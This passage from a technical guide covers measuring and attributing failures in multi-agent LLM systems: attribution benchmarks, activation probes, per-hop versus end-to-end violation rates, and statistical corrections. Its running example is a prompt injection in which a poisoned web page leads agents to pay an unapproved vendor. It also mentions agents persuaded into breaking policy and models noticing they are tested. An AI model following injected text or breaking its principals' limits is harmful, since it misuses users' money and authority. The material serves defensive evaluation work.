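The Who&When annotators spent days labelling failed runs by hand, which gives developers a reason to use a model instead. An automated attributor reads the trace of a failed run and names one agent and one step. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the agent the annotators chose, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step.

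Agent accuracy is usually higher than step accuracy because a run has fewer agents than steps, and an attributor can name the right agent for the wrong reason. In the booking, the manager briefs the reader and later reports to the orchestrator. If the manager left the $500 limit out of its brief and the attributor picks the manager's report as the error, it gets the agent right but the step wrong, and a developer who acted on that answer would fix the wrong message.

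### Three ways to prompt a model

Who&When covers 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of them, each for a single task, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps. Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, had GPT-4o attribute the failures in three ways:

- Whole trace at once: the model reads the complete log and names an agent and a step.
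- Step by step: the model reads the log in order, judges each step, and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

The table averages their results over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the task. The token counts are for long runs.

| Procedure | Tokens | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
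|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 17,106 | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | – | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's main results, 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different procedures. Reading the whole trace identified the agent most often but did worse than chance on the step. The best step result was only 2.6 points above chance.

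A model that reads the whole trace can compare the agents, but it has trouble picking out one step in a long log. A model that goes step by step judges each one without the later steps, and its search ends at the first step it flags, even if that step is correct. If it wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, it would reach a mistake at step 30 in only 23% of runs. Binary search can't recover from choosing the wrong half. A trace of 128 steps requires seven correct choices in a row, and a model that made each one correctly 80% of the time would find the step in 21% of runs.

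Zhang and colleagues also combined two procedures on the long runs. The model first read the whole trace to name an agent, then went through that agent's actions step by step. The combination used 149,177 tokens and raised step accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% for the step-by-step procedure alone. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three basic procedures almost never found the exact step.

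Near misses are more common than exact matches. On long runs, reading the whole trace gave an answer within five steps of the labeled step 43.1% of the time. A developer can use such an answer to decide where to start reading, but it's too imprecise for counting violations by hop, because a window of 11 steps can include several handovers.

### What newer models score

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five newer commercial models on part of Who&When:

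| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, because every figure in the table then corresponds to a whole number of runs. For example, Terra's 52.4% is 33 out of 63, and Opus 4.8's 39.3% is 11 out of 28. These sets would be half of the short runs in Who&When and just under half of the long ones, which makes sense because the study also needed runs for training.

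Most of the ranking is uncertain because the sets are so small. Terra leads by only one run on short runs, and Opus 4.8 leads by only one on long runs. The 95% confidence intervals are 40% to 64% for Terra's step accuracy on short runs, 24% to 58% for Opus 4.8's step accuracy on long runs, and 64% to 92% for Opus 5's agent accuracy on long runs.

The improvement since 2025 is clearer. The best of the three original procedures found the step in 25.5% of short runs, even when the model had the correct answer, and Terra's entire interval is above that. Commercial models found the step in 7 to 11 of the 28 long runs, and much smaller models found it in 0 to 3. This difference is larger than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they say that the commercial models only modestly outperform the smaller ones.

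Opus 5 found the right agent in 23 of the 28 long runs, and the right step in 10 of those 23. In the other 13, a developer relying on its answer would have examined the right agent but the wrong step.

### Information that a model holds but does not report

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state contains more information about the failing step than its answer does. They had seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, read each failed trace once, and recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) at the end of every step. On a separate set of labelled runs, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations of failing steps from those of other steps. For a new run, they scored every step with the probe and took the highest-scoring one as the failing step.

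In their second experiment, grafting, Zheng and colleagues changed the model's answer using its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text it draws on. Locator heads are those that concentrated on the labelled failing step more often than others in the training runs. Writer heads are those that contribute most to the step number the model gives as its answer. On a new run, a vote among the locator heads selects a step, and grafting adds a signal to the writer heads that pushes the answer towards that step. Grafting needs no label for the new run, but choosing the locator heads requires labelled runs.

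The table shows the range of step accuracy across the seven models, using the best of three prompting procedures for each.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 11.1–23.8% | 3.6–17.9% |
| Grafting | 22.2–38.1% | 10.7–28.6% |
| Probe | 36.5–47.6% | 17.9–28.6% |

Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both kinds of run. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have information about the failing step that they don't report, and that poor answers don't necessarily mean a lack of ability.

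The probe had an advantage, though, because it was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. It may have learned what labelled steps tend to look like. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this a serious possibility. Its linear model, trained on little more than the words and word fragments in each step and without using a language model, found the failing step in 37.5% of 126 short Who&When runs, about the same as the weakest probes. Position alone is a less likely explanation, because a rule trained only on where steps fall in the run scored 15.9% on the same runs.

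The grafting results are better evidence that the information affects what a model can report, since the model still produces the final answer. But the locator heads also come from labelled runs, so they could reflect the same regularities. Neither experiment involved the commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't read.

### What fuller traces add

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark to measure how much it matters that Who&When's logs leave out what agents read. They ran three systems on question-answering and coding tasks and kept the 220 failed runs. Two of the systems have several agents. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single coding agent, but the annotators treated its planning and tool-use components separately. Software between the agents and their models recorded every prompt and response, along with the tool results. The benchmark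 also includes each system's configuration and an environment for rerunning it.

The best method without replay was an agent that could look up the input and output of any step. Using GPT-4o and given the correct answers, it scored as follows:

| What the attributor could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
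| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that step accuracy is more sensitive to missing information than agent accuracy, since full traces improved step accuracy by 76% and agent accuracy by 22%. In percentage points, however, the gains are almost equal, at 13 and 12. The row without inputs is the most useful for measuring a hierarchy, because an evaluator who can't see what the manager received can't tell whether the manager dropped the $500 limit or never had it.

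Replay added less, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. The attributor proposed up to three candidate steps, restarted the run at each one with an input changed to avoid the suspected error, and checked whether the next three steps went as expected. Because the replay stopped there, it didn't test whether the correction would have prevented the failure.

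Two results make it hard to choose a procedure from published rankings. First, reading the whole trace gave better step accuracy here than going step by step (28.1% against 16.7%), the opposite of the ranking in Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer traces overloaded the step-by-step prompts. Second, accuracy in Magentic-One depended on when the failure happened. The attributor found 8% of the failing steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last, but failures were concentrated in the early steps, where the orchestrator plans and delegates. If the same is true of broken instructions, attributors will be worst at finding instructions lost at the first handoff, where Xu and colleagues found most of the losses.

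### Graphs, trained attributors and replay

Several newer methods try to separate the original mistake from the steps that repeat it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) propose EMFA in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA first finds the step where the failure becomes visible, then builds a graph of which steps used information from which others. It traces the graph backwards to identify the steps that could have contributed, and a model labels where an error appears, spreads or disappears. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

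The table gives step accuracy on Who&When without access to the correct answers, from the comparison by Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Type | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | Prompt | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| AgenTracer | Trained model | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| GraphTracer | Trained model using a graph | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| CHIEF | Causal graph | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | Error-propagation graph | 50.0% | 32.8% |

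EMFA leads CHIEF by 19 runs to 17 on the 58 long runs. With GPT-4o, an old model, EMFA scores close to the newest models in the study by Zheng and colleagues, which used no graph. But a newer model doesn't automatically improve EMFA, whose step accuracy on short runs was only about 40% with three more recent open models. EMFA also applies fixed rules to borderline cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. If a developer would decide those cases differently, the published accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the answers would be.

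Trained attributors need many labelled failures. AgenTracer's developers trained the open model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Researchers can also get labels by injecting an error into a run, since they then know where it is. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains 12,326 such runs.

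High scores on injected errors can be misleading. Duan and colleagues trained and tested their word-based model separately on each benchmark. It found 90.9% of the injected errors in the text runs of Who&When Pro, and still found 86.8% after the researchers hid the words that carried the content. It found only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant. This suggests that injected errors leave signs in the structure or style of a step that an attributor can detect without understanding the mistake.

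The model also transferred poorly to new systems. When Duan and colleagues held out each agent framework in turn, step accuracy over all runs fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% that always naming the last step would have scored. A custom hierarchy would be similarly unfamiliar to the model, so its users shouldn't expect the 90.9% figure to apply.

Position rules are a useful check on any attributor. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures in their data, mostly because of how the labels were defined. For failures whose decisive step replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting the difference:

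Positional lift = the attributor's step accuracy − the accuracy of the best position rule

The best position rule names the first, middle or last step, whichever works best on a separate half of the runs. On the published figures, the word-based model beats this rule by roughly 18 points on TraceElephant but does slightly worse than the rule on unseen frameworks.

Methods that rerun the system should provide stronger evidence, but the reruns may be inaccurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed several methods that do this, including DoVer, REFLECT and Shah's Causal Agent Replay. None reported how often an unedited replay matched the original run. EMFA's final check doesn't rerun anything, so its judgement that a correction would have made the run succeed is a prediction.

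An attributor can also be more useful for shortlisting steps than for picking one. The word-based model placed the labelled step among its top three in 77.8% of the short Who&When runs. These runs average only about nine steps, though, and simply ranking steps by the words they share with the task gets 65.9%. In and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked the steps that experts had marked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. In the long runs of their benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. Combining answers from three different models raised the best score to about 0.50. In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made models look incapable by accepting only one answer. The ranking scores partly support this, but they don't measure how often the top-ranked step caused the failure.

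### From wrong answers to broken instructions

The runs in Who&When and TraceElephant failed because the system gave a wrong answer or wrote code that didn't pass its tests. When a system instead breaks an instruction, the evaluator usually knows the rule and can find the action that broke it. The attributor then only has to find out what led the system to that action.

Tests of attribution with and without the correct answer are the closest evidence on how much knowing the standard helps. In Who&When, providing the answer raised step-by-step accuracy on short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%. In TraceElephant, it raised the best method without replay from 26.1% to 30.3%. A known rule could help more, because an attributor can check every step against it, while the correct answer mainly helps to judge the result.

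AgentRx already works this way. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy, the system checks each step against them, and a judge receives the results. An evaluator who has the root instructions can supply the constraints directly. But the $500 limit and the approved-vendor rule would flag only the payment, since no earlier message spends money. To find the earlier faults, the evaluator has to add constraints on the handovers, for example that every brief states the limit and every report gives the source of a payment request.

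Attribution may also be harder for broken instructions than for wrong answers, because an agent can break an instruction and still complete the task. Of the 18 attacked bookings that paid QuickHold, 12 also completed the user's task. An attributor prompted to explain a task failure has none to explain in those 12 runs, so its prompt has to name the violation instead. Attributors trained only on failed tasks may also perform worse on runs where the task was completed.

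The benchmark in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It contains more than 1,300 runs, some from AgentDojo, and includes unsafe actions caused by injected instructions. The attributor receives the action to be explained and ranks everything that came before it. The labels mark one primary cause and, for some unsafe actions, a chain of further steps that led to the action. In the booking example, they would probably mark the web page's text as the primary cause and the two reports as the chain. This would show the attack's route, but the evaluator would still have to decide which agent to fix.

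Attribution may also be harder in hierarchies than in single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro from its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

### What attribution errors do to a table of hops

Suppose an evaluator has 100 bookings that broke a root instruction and wants to know which of the five hops caused them. The orchestrator's first brief caused 60, and each of the other four hops caused 10. The attributor is right 40% of the time, close to the best result on long runs in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and its errors fall equally on the other four hops. For accuracy a and k hops, the expected count at a hop is:

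Recorded = a × violations caused there + (1 − a) × violations caused elsewhere ÷ (k − 1)

| Hop | Violations caused | Violations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's brief | 60 | 30 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 17.5 |

The first hop still ranks first, but it now appears to cause less than twice as many violations as each of the others, when it actually causes six times as many. The table also misrepresents repairs. If a developer halves the violations caused by the first hop, its recorded count falls from 30 to 18, but the count for every other hop also falls, from 17.5 to 13, although those hops have not changed.

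If the errors aren't spread evenly, the order can change too. Suppose a system has three hops, and the attributor's accuracy at each hop equals its accuracy in the corresponding third of Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One runs. Wrong answers are again split equally between the other two hops. This is only an illustration, because the accuracy figures are for exact steps in a different task.

| Hop | Violations caused | Accuracy | Violations recorded |
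|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 8% | 18 |
| Second | 20 | 19% | 36 |
| Third | 20 | 52% | 46 |

The hop that caused most of the violations now has the lowest count, and collecting more runs would only make this incorrect ranking look more certain.

An evaluator can correct the counts if they know how often the attributor confuses each hop with every other hop. In the five-hop example, the evaluator would subtract 15 from each recorded count and multiply the result by four, which also magnifies the random variation. With 100 violations, the corrected count for the first hop would be 60 on average, but could easily range from 25 to 95. With 1,000 violations, the range would be about 490 to 710 around a true count of 600. The confusion rates have to come from labelled runs of the same system, and errors in those rates add to the uncertainty.

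Agent-level totals lose less information than the hop counts above. With the booking's three agents, 82% accuracy and evenly spread errors, the recorded differences between agents would be 73% of their true size, compared with 25% for the hop counts. Zhang and colleagues found some support for using totals this way. On the long runs, all three of their procedures most often blamed the web-browsing agent, as the annotators did, even though the procedures were often wrong about individual runs. An agent that takes most of the steps might be blamed most often even if an attributor picked steps at random, so an evaluator should compare the totals with those from random picks.

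Totals by agent are enough to decide which model to replace or which prompt to rewrite first. But they don't separate the manager's failure to pass down the $500 limit from its failure to stop the QuickHold request, and these two failures need different fixes.

If the evaluator knows what text to look for, logged markers are a better basis for the hop table than a model's guess. Searching each brief for the limit, or each message for a planted code, finds the hop where the text disappeared or got through. But an exact search misses paraphrases, and a marker doesn't show why an agent ignored a limit it had received. The cleaning fee example, where the orchestrator checked the listed price but not the final total, had no planted text to follow. An attributor can suggest where to look in such cases, but a person should confirm the step before it enters the table.

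## Running the measurement and reading disagreements

Most of the work comes before the first scored run, because once the runs are over, an evaluator can't recover a message that the system never logged or test a hop that no run reached.

### The order of work

1. Write down the root instructions and what each agent may do under them. For each instruction, state what would break it, such as whether the $500 limit covers payments that a vendor later refunds.
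2. Choose entry points that reach every hop. In the booking, a poisoned web page may never get past the reader, so the evaluator also needs runs that start with an altered report to the manager or to the orchestrator.
3. Log everything each agent receives and produces, including briefs, reports, tool calls, tool results and blocked actions. Record the version, provider and settings of every model.
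4. Run clean and attacked versions of the same tasks, with the same limits on time and rounds, and repeat each one.
5. Score the hops and the whole runs separately. Whoever scores a handover shouldn't know how the run ended, because any brief looks worse after a violation.
6. Attribute the violations, and use replay to confirm the ones that will decide a repair.

For the booking, the first step might produce this list:

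| Agent | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Pay approved vendors up to $500 in total | Pay anyone else |
| Manager | Compare offers and brief the reader | Raise the limit or approve a vendor |
| Reader | Open web pages and report on them | Submit forms or give out card details |

With this list, a reader that types the client's card number into a form has committed a violation, even if no money moves.

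*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Agent evaluations are outside its formal scope, but the network says the practices apply to many of them. It advises evaluators to start with small runs, and to adjust prompts and settings on different tasks from those used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the tasks for that result. For an evaluator with 200 tasks, that could be as few as 40, too few to rule out a rare violation.

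The small runs should test the tasks as well as the system. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark, such as expected answers that contradicted the stated policy. Removing those tasks raised the average chance that an agent would succeed five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. Test materials can also let a model infer that it is being tested. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, mention that error messages in AgentHarm showed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

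A hop metric should also change when the evaluator makes adherence harder. Mazumder and colleagues tested this by raising the pressure in three steps. Broken constraints became more common, with a rank correlation of 0.21 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.36). The correlation for leaks between tasks was 0.15, but its interval included zero, so the test doesn't establish that the leakage metric works.

### What the counts can support

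The attack success rate (ASR) in the attacked bookings was 18 out of 200, or 9%. The textbook 95% interval for a share p of n runs is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives 5.0% to 13.0%. For rare events this interval breaks down. If an attack never succeeds in 40 runs, the interval is 0% to 0%, as if the attack could never work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for this reason:

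(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 18 in 200 the Wilson interval is 5.8% to 13.8%, and for zero in 40 it is 0% to 8.8%. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can use a one-sided 95% bound, which is about 7% for zero in 40. An attack that works 7.2% of the time would still fail all 40 attempts in one test out of 20. The formula in *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) has the wrong denominator and gives 9.6% instead of 8.8% for zero in 40.

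*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several intervals on simulated data. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

Deeper hops have fewer runs, so their rates are less certain:

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader to manager | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
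| Manager to orchestrator | 45 of 60 | 75% | 62.8% to 84.2% |
| Orchestrator to payment | 18 of 45 | 40% | 27.0% to 54.5% |
| Whole run (ASR) | 18 of 200 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |

The evaluator would need about 890 attacked runs to get 200 in which the attack reaches the orchestrator from a web page. Starting some runs at the manager's report requires fewer runs, but it measures a different entry point. The interval for the ASR should come from the whole runs, because multiplying the ends of the three hop intervals would give 4.1% to 16.8%, which is too wide.

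All these intervals assume independent runs. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. If each task has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, a standard approximation is:

Effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 200 runs were 20 bookings repeated ten times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between repeats of the same booking, they would give about as much information as 54 independent runs, and the interval for the ASR would widen to roughly 4% to 20%. Further repeats of those 20 bookings would never give more information than 67 independent runs.

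The correction is often large. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) handles repeated trials by resampling whole groups of related trials and recalculating the result 2,000 times, which gave intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. Events within one run are also related. For coding agents, *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that accounting for this relationship widened intervals by up to 14 times, so an evaluator shouldn't count five hops in one run as five independent observations. Reworded tasks need the same treatment. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) has 600 requests derived from 60 originals, and it groups each original with its variants when calculating standard errors. But Bowyer and colleagues found that grouped standard errors still gave intervals with the wrong coverage when samples were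 small, and they prefer a Bayesian model for such data. Adding more tasks is safer if the evaluator has the resources.

The right interval also depends on what the score should describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of tasks from performance on the wider population of similar tasks. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. Repeating the 20 bookings more times makes their score more precise, but estimating how the system handles bookings in general requires more bookings.

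### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose 2% of hops contain a violation, and a judge model catches 90% of violations but also wrongly flags 5% of clean hops. In 1,000 hops, it flags 18 of the 20 violations and 49 of the 980 clean hops, so the measured violation rate is 6.7% and nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

If the evaluator knows the judge's two rates, the error can be removed:

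True rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected violation rate here is (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical screening. The 90% and 5% rates have to come from hops that people have also labelled. Violations can be much more common in that labelled set than in real runs, because the formula treats the two rates separately.

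*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that the correction is undefined if the judge flags clean hops at the same rate as violations, because the denominator is then zero. The correction can also give negative rates. If the judge had flagged only 4% of hops, the corrected rate would be −1.2%, which an evaluator could report only as zero with an upper limit.

Uncertainty about the judge is usually a bigger problem. If the 90% detection rate came from 100 labelled violations and the 5% false-alarm rate from 100 labelled clean hops, the interval that Lee and colleagues propose for the corrected 2% runs from 0% to 6.5%. Almost all of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, so labelling 1,000 clean hops instead of 100 would narrow it to 0% to 4.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few cases of each kind first, then using the remaining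 labels where they reduce the uncertainty most.

The judge's error rates may also differ between the things being compared. Suppose the manager's hop also has a true violation rate of 2%, but the judge wrongly flags only 2% of its clean cases because the manager writes more clearly. The reported rate would be 3.8%. If the evaluator corrected it using the 5% false-alarm rate measured on the reader's hop, the result would be negative, making the manager look perfect.

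Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with shared judge error rates can make the better model look worse with high statistical confidence. On biology questions, one judge distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for another. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each system before sharing any labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists the assumption of constant judge error as a limitation of its own correction, which applies rates from 164 labelled pairs to 65,704 others. In a hierarchy, the evaluator should measure the judge on each kind of hop, because judging a tool call is very different from judging a prose report.

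When violations are rare, checking the flags by hand can work better than correcting the rate. In the example, people would read all 67 flagged hops and find the 18 real violations. They would also need to read some unflagged hops to check for missed cases, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. If a random 300 of the 933 unflagged hops contained no violation, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the judge had missed at most 7. The violation rate in these 1,000 hops would then be between 1.8% and 2.5%. This would require 367 human labels. An estimate of the rate for future runs would also have the usual sampling uncertainty.

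### Reading the two levels together

The share of runs with a failed hop can equal the share that end in a violation even when these are mostly different runs. Suppose that 20 of 200 runs contain a failed hop and 20 end in a violation, so both rates are 10%. If only 5 runs are in both groups, then 15 runs ended in a violation even though every hop passed, and another 15 had a failed hop but ended without a violation. The evaluator should therefore sort runs into the four combinations of hop result and whole-run result, then investigate why runs fall into each group.

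| Hops | Whole run | Possible reason | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | The hop metric uses the wrong standard, such as local adherence | Rescore the same traces against the root instructions |
| Good | Bad | An instruction was lost and no hop metric looked for it | Search every brief for it, then restore it and rerun |
| Good | Bad | Checks miss the same violations, or branches share a limit | Count joint misses, and add up the branches' actions |
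| Bad | Good | A later agent repaired the failure | Plant the failure at that hop and count the repairs |
| Bad | Good | A check downstream blocked the violation | Turn the check off in a sandbox, then test it on violations from real branches |
| Bad | Good | Luck | Use tasks in which the lost instruction changes the right action |
| Good | Good | The system is sound, or some hops had nothing to resist | Check how many runs reached each hop, and start attacks at any hop with few |
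| Bad | Bad | The failed hop caused the violation, or only accompanied it | Correct the earliest failed hop and replay |

When per-hop scores are high but the end-to-end score is low, rescoring should come first because it needs no new runs. It would explain the cleaning fee example, since every agent there did what the agent above it asked. If rescoring finds nothing, small per-hop failure rates may be adding up over many hops.

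Luck is easy to mistake for repair because the run passes either way. In a test where the best-equipped rooms all cost more than $500, a system that had relied on luck would start to overspend, but one that restores a missing limit would not.

Good per-hop and end-to-end results deserve some suspicion, particularly in attacked runs, where an early agent may have left the later ones untested. The evaluator should also insert a violation into a trace by hand to confirm that the scoring detects it.

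### Which score should decide

A release decision should be based on the end-to-end violation rate and completed work. The upper end of the violation rate's interval has to be below the rate the operator will accept, and the interval has to describe the population of tasks the system will face. A good hop score can't compensate for a bad end-to-end result.

Regression testing checks whether a change has made the system worse. A fixed set of tasks is enough for this, and hop scores often reveal a decline sooner. Suppose a new prompt doubles the share of briefs in which the manager drops the limit, from 10% to 20%, and also doubles the share of runs that end in a violation, from 2% to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 200 runs of each version at the hop, but about 1,140 end to end. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*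 advises developers to follow pass rates over batches of runs, because a single run is too noisy to block a code change. The batch should still include the end-to-end score, since a new version may pass every old hop test and fail in a new way.

Hop scores and replay should decide where to look for a fault. An end-to-end score only confirms that a repair worked.

To compare two designs, the evaluator should run both on the same tasks and compare end-to-end violations and completed work. Hop scores aren't comparable if one design has three hops and the other has five. Using the same tasks also makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the old design pays QuickHold in 18 of 200 different tasks and the new design in 9. Treating these as unrelated samples gives a difference of 4.5 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 9.4, so the designs might be equally safe. But if the new design's 9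 failures are all on tasks that the old one also failed, the designs disagree on 9 tasks, and the new one does better on all of them. If the designs were equally safe, a split that lopsided would happen only 0.4% of the time.

There is a reasonable case for using end-to-end scores alone. An untidy brief between agents doesn't harm users unless it affects what the system does. Per-hop scores need more judging, and every judge adds errors. They can also penalise harmless variations, which is why Google recommends checking outcomes instead of a fixed sequence of steps when a task has several valid solutions. Kirgis and colleagues also raise the objection, against their own position, that an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from running extra tasks than from reading logs.

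They reply that an evaluator learns more, and at lower cost, from reading a small set of logs closely than from additional runs. They answer the separate objection that only outcomes matter by saying that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice. In their customer-service runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed five times in a row, but users persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the company's policy about four times as often. This is a good argument against scoring only completed tasks, but a weaker one for hop scores, because an end-to-end check of every refund and upgrade would have shown the same difference.

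The better arguments for hop scores are that they need fewer runs to detect a change and that they record near misses, which an end-to-end score counts as successes. Both advantages matter most if the developer will keep changing the system. An end-to-end score that covers every action is enough for a single decision about a system that won't change.

### The least to report

A reader can't judge a result from one percentage. At a minimum, the evaluator should publish:

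- the root instructions, what counts as breaking each one, and whether the hop scores measure local or root adherence
- the models, their providers, the layout of the hierarchy, and the limits on time and rounds
- the number of different tasks and the number of runs of each
- benign utility, utility under attack with its definition, and the violation rate in clean runs
- ASR for each entry point and attacker's goal
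- for each hop, how many runs reached it and how many passed the violation or the attack on, with "not reached" where the count is zero
- over-deference and over-refusal, each with its own denominator
- the number of runs in each combination of good or bad hops and good or bad outcome
- the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, the number of human labels behind them, and the scores before and after correction
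- the number of runs that crashed, timed out or were left out, with the reason
- an interval for every rate, and whether it allows for repeated runs of the same task

An analysis can easily omit the count of unfinished runs. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues filter incomplete runs out of the database before analysis. This filtering is sensible for studying refusals, but in a hierarchy a run may time out because two agents kept passing a forbidden request back and forth, and removing that run would hide a failure.
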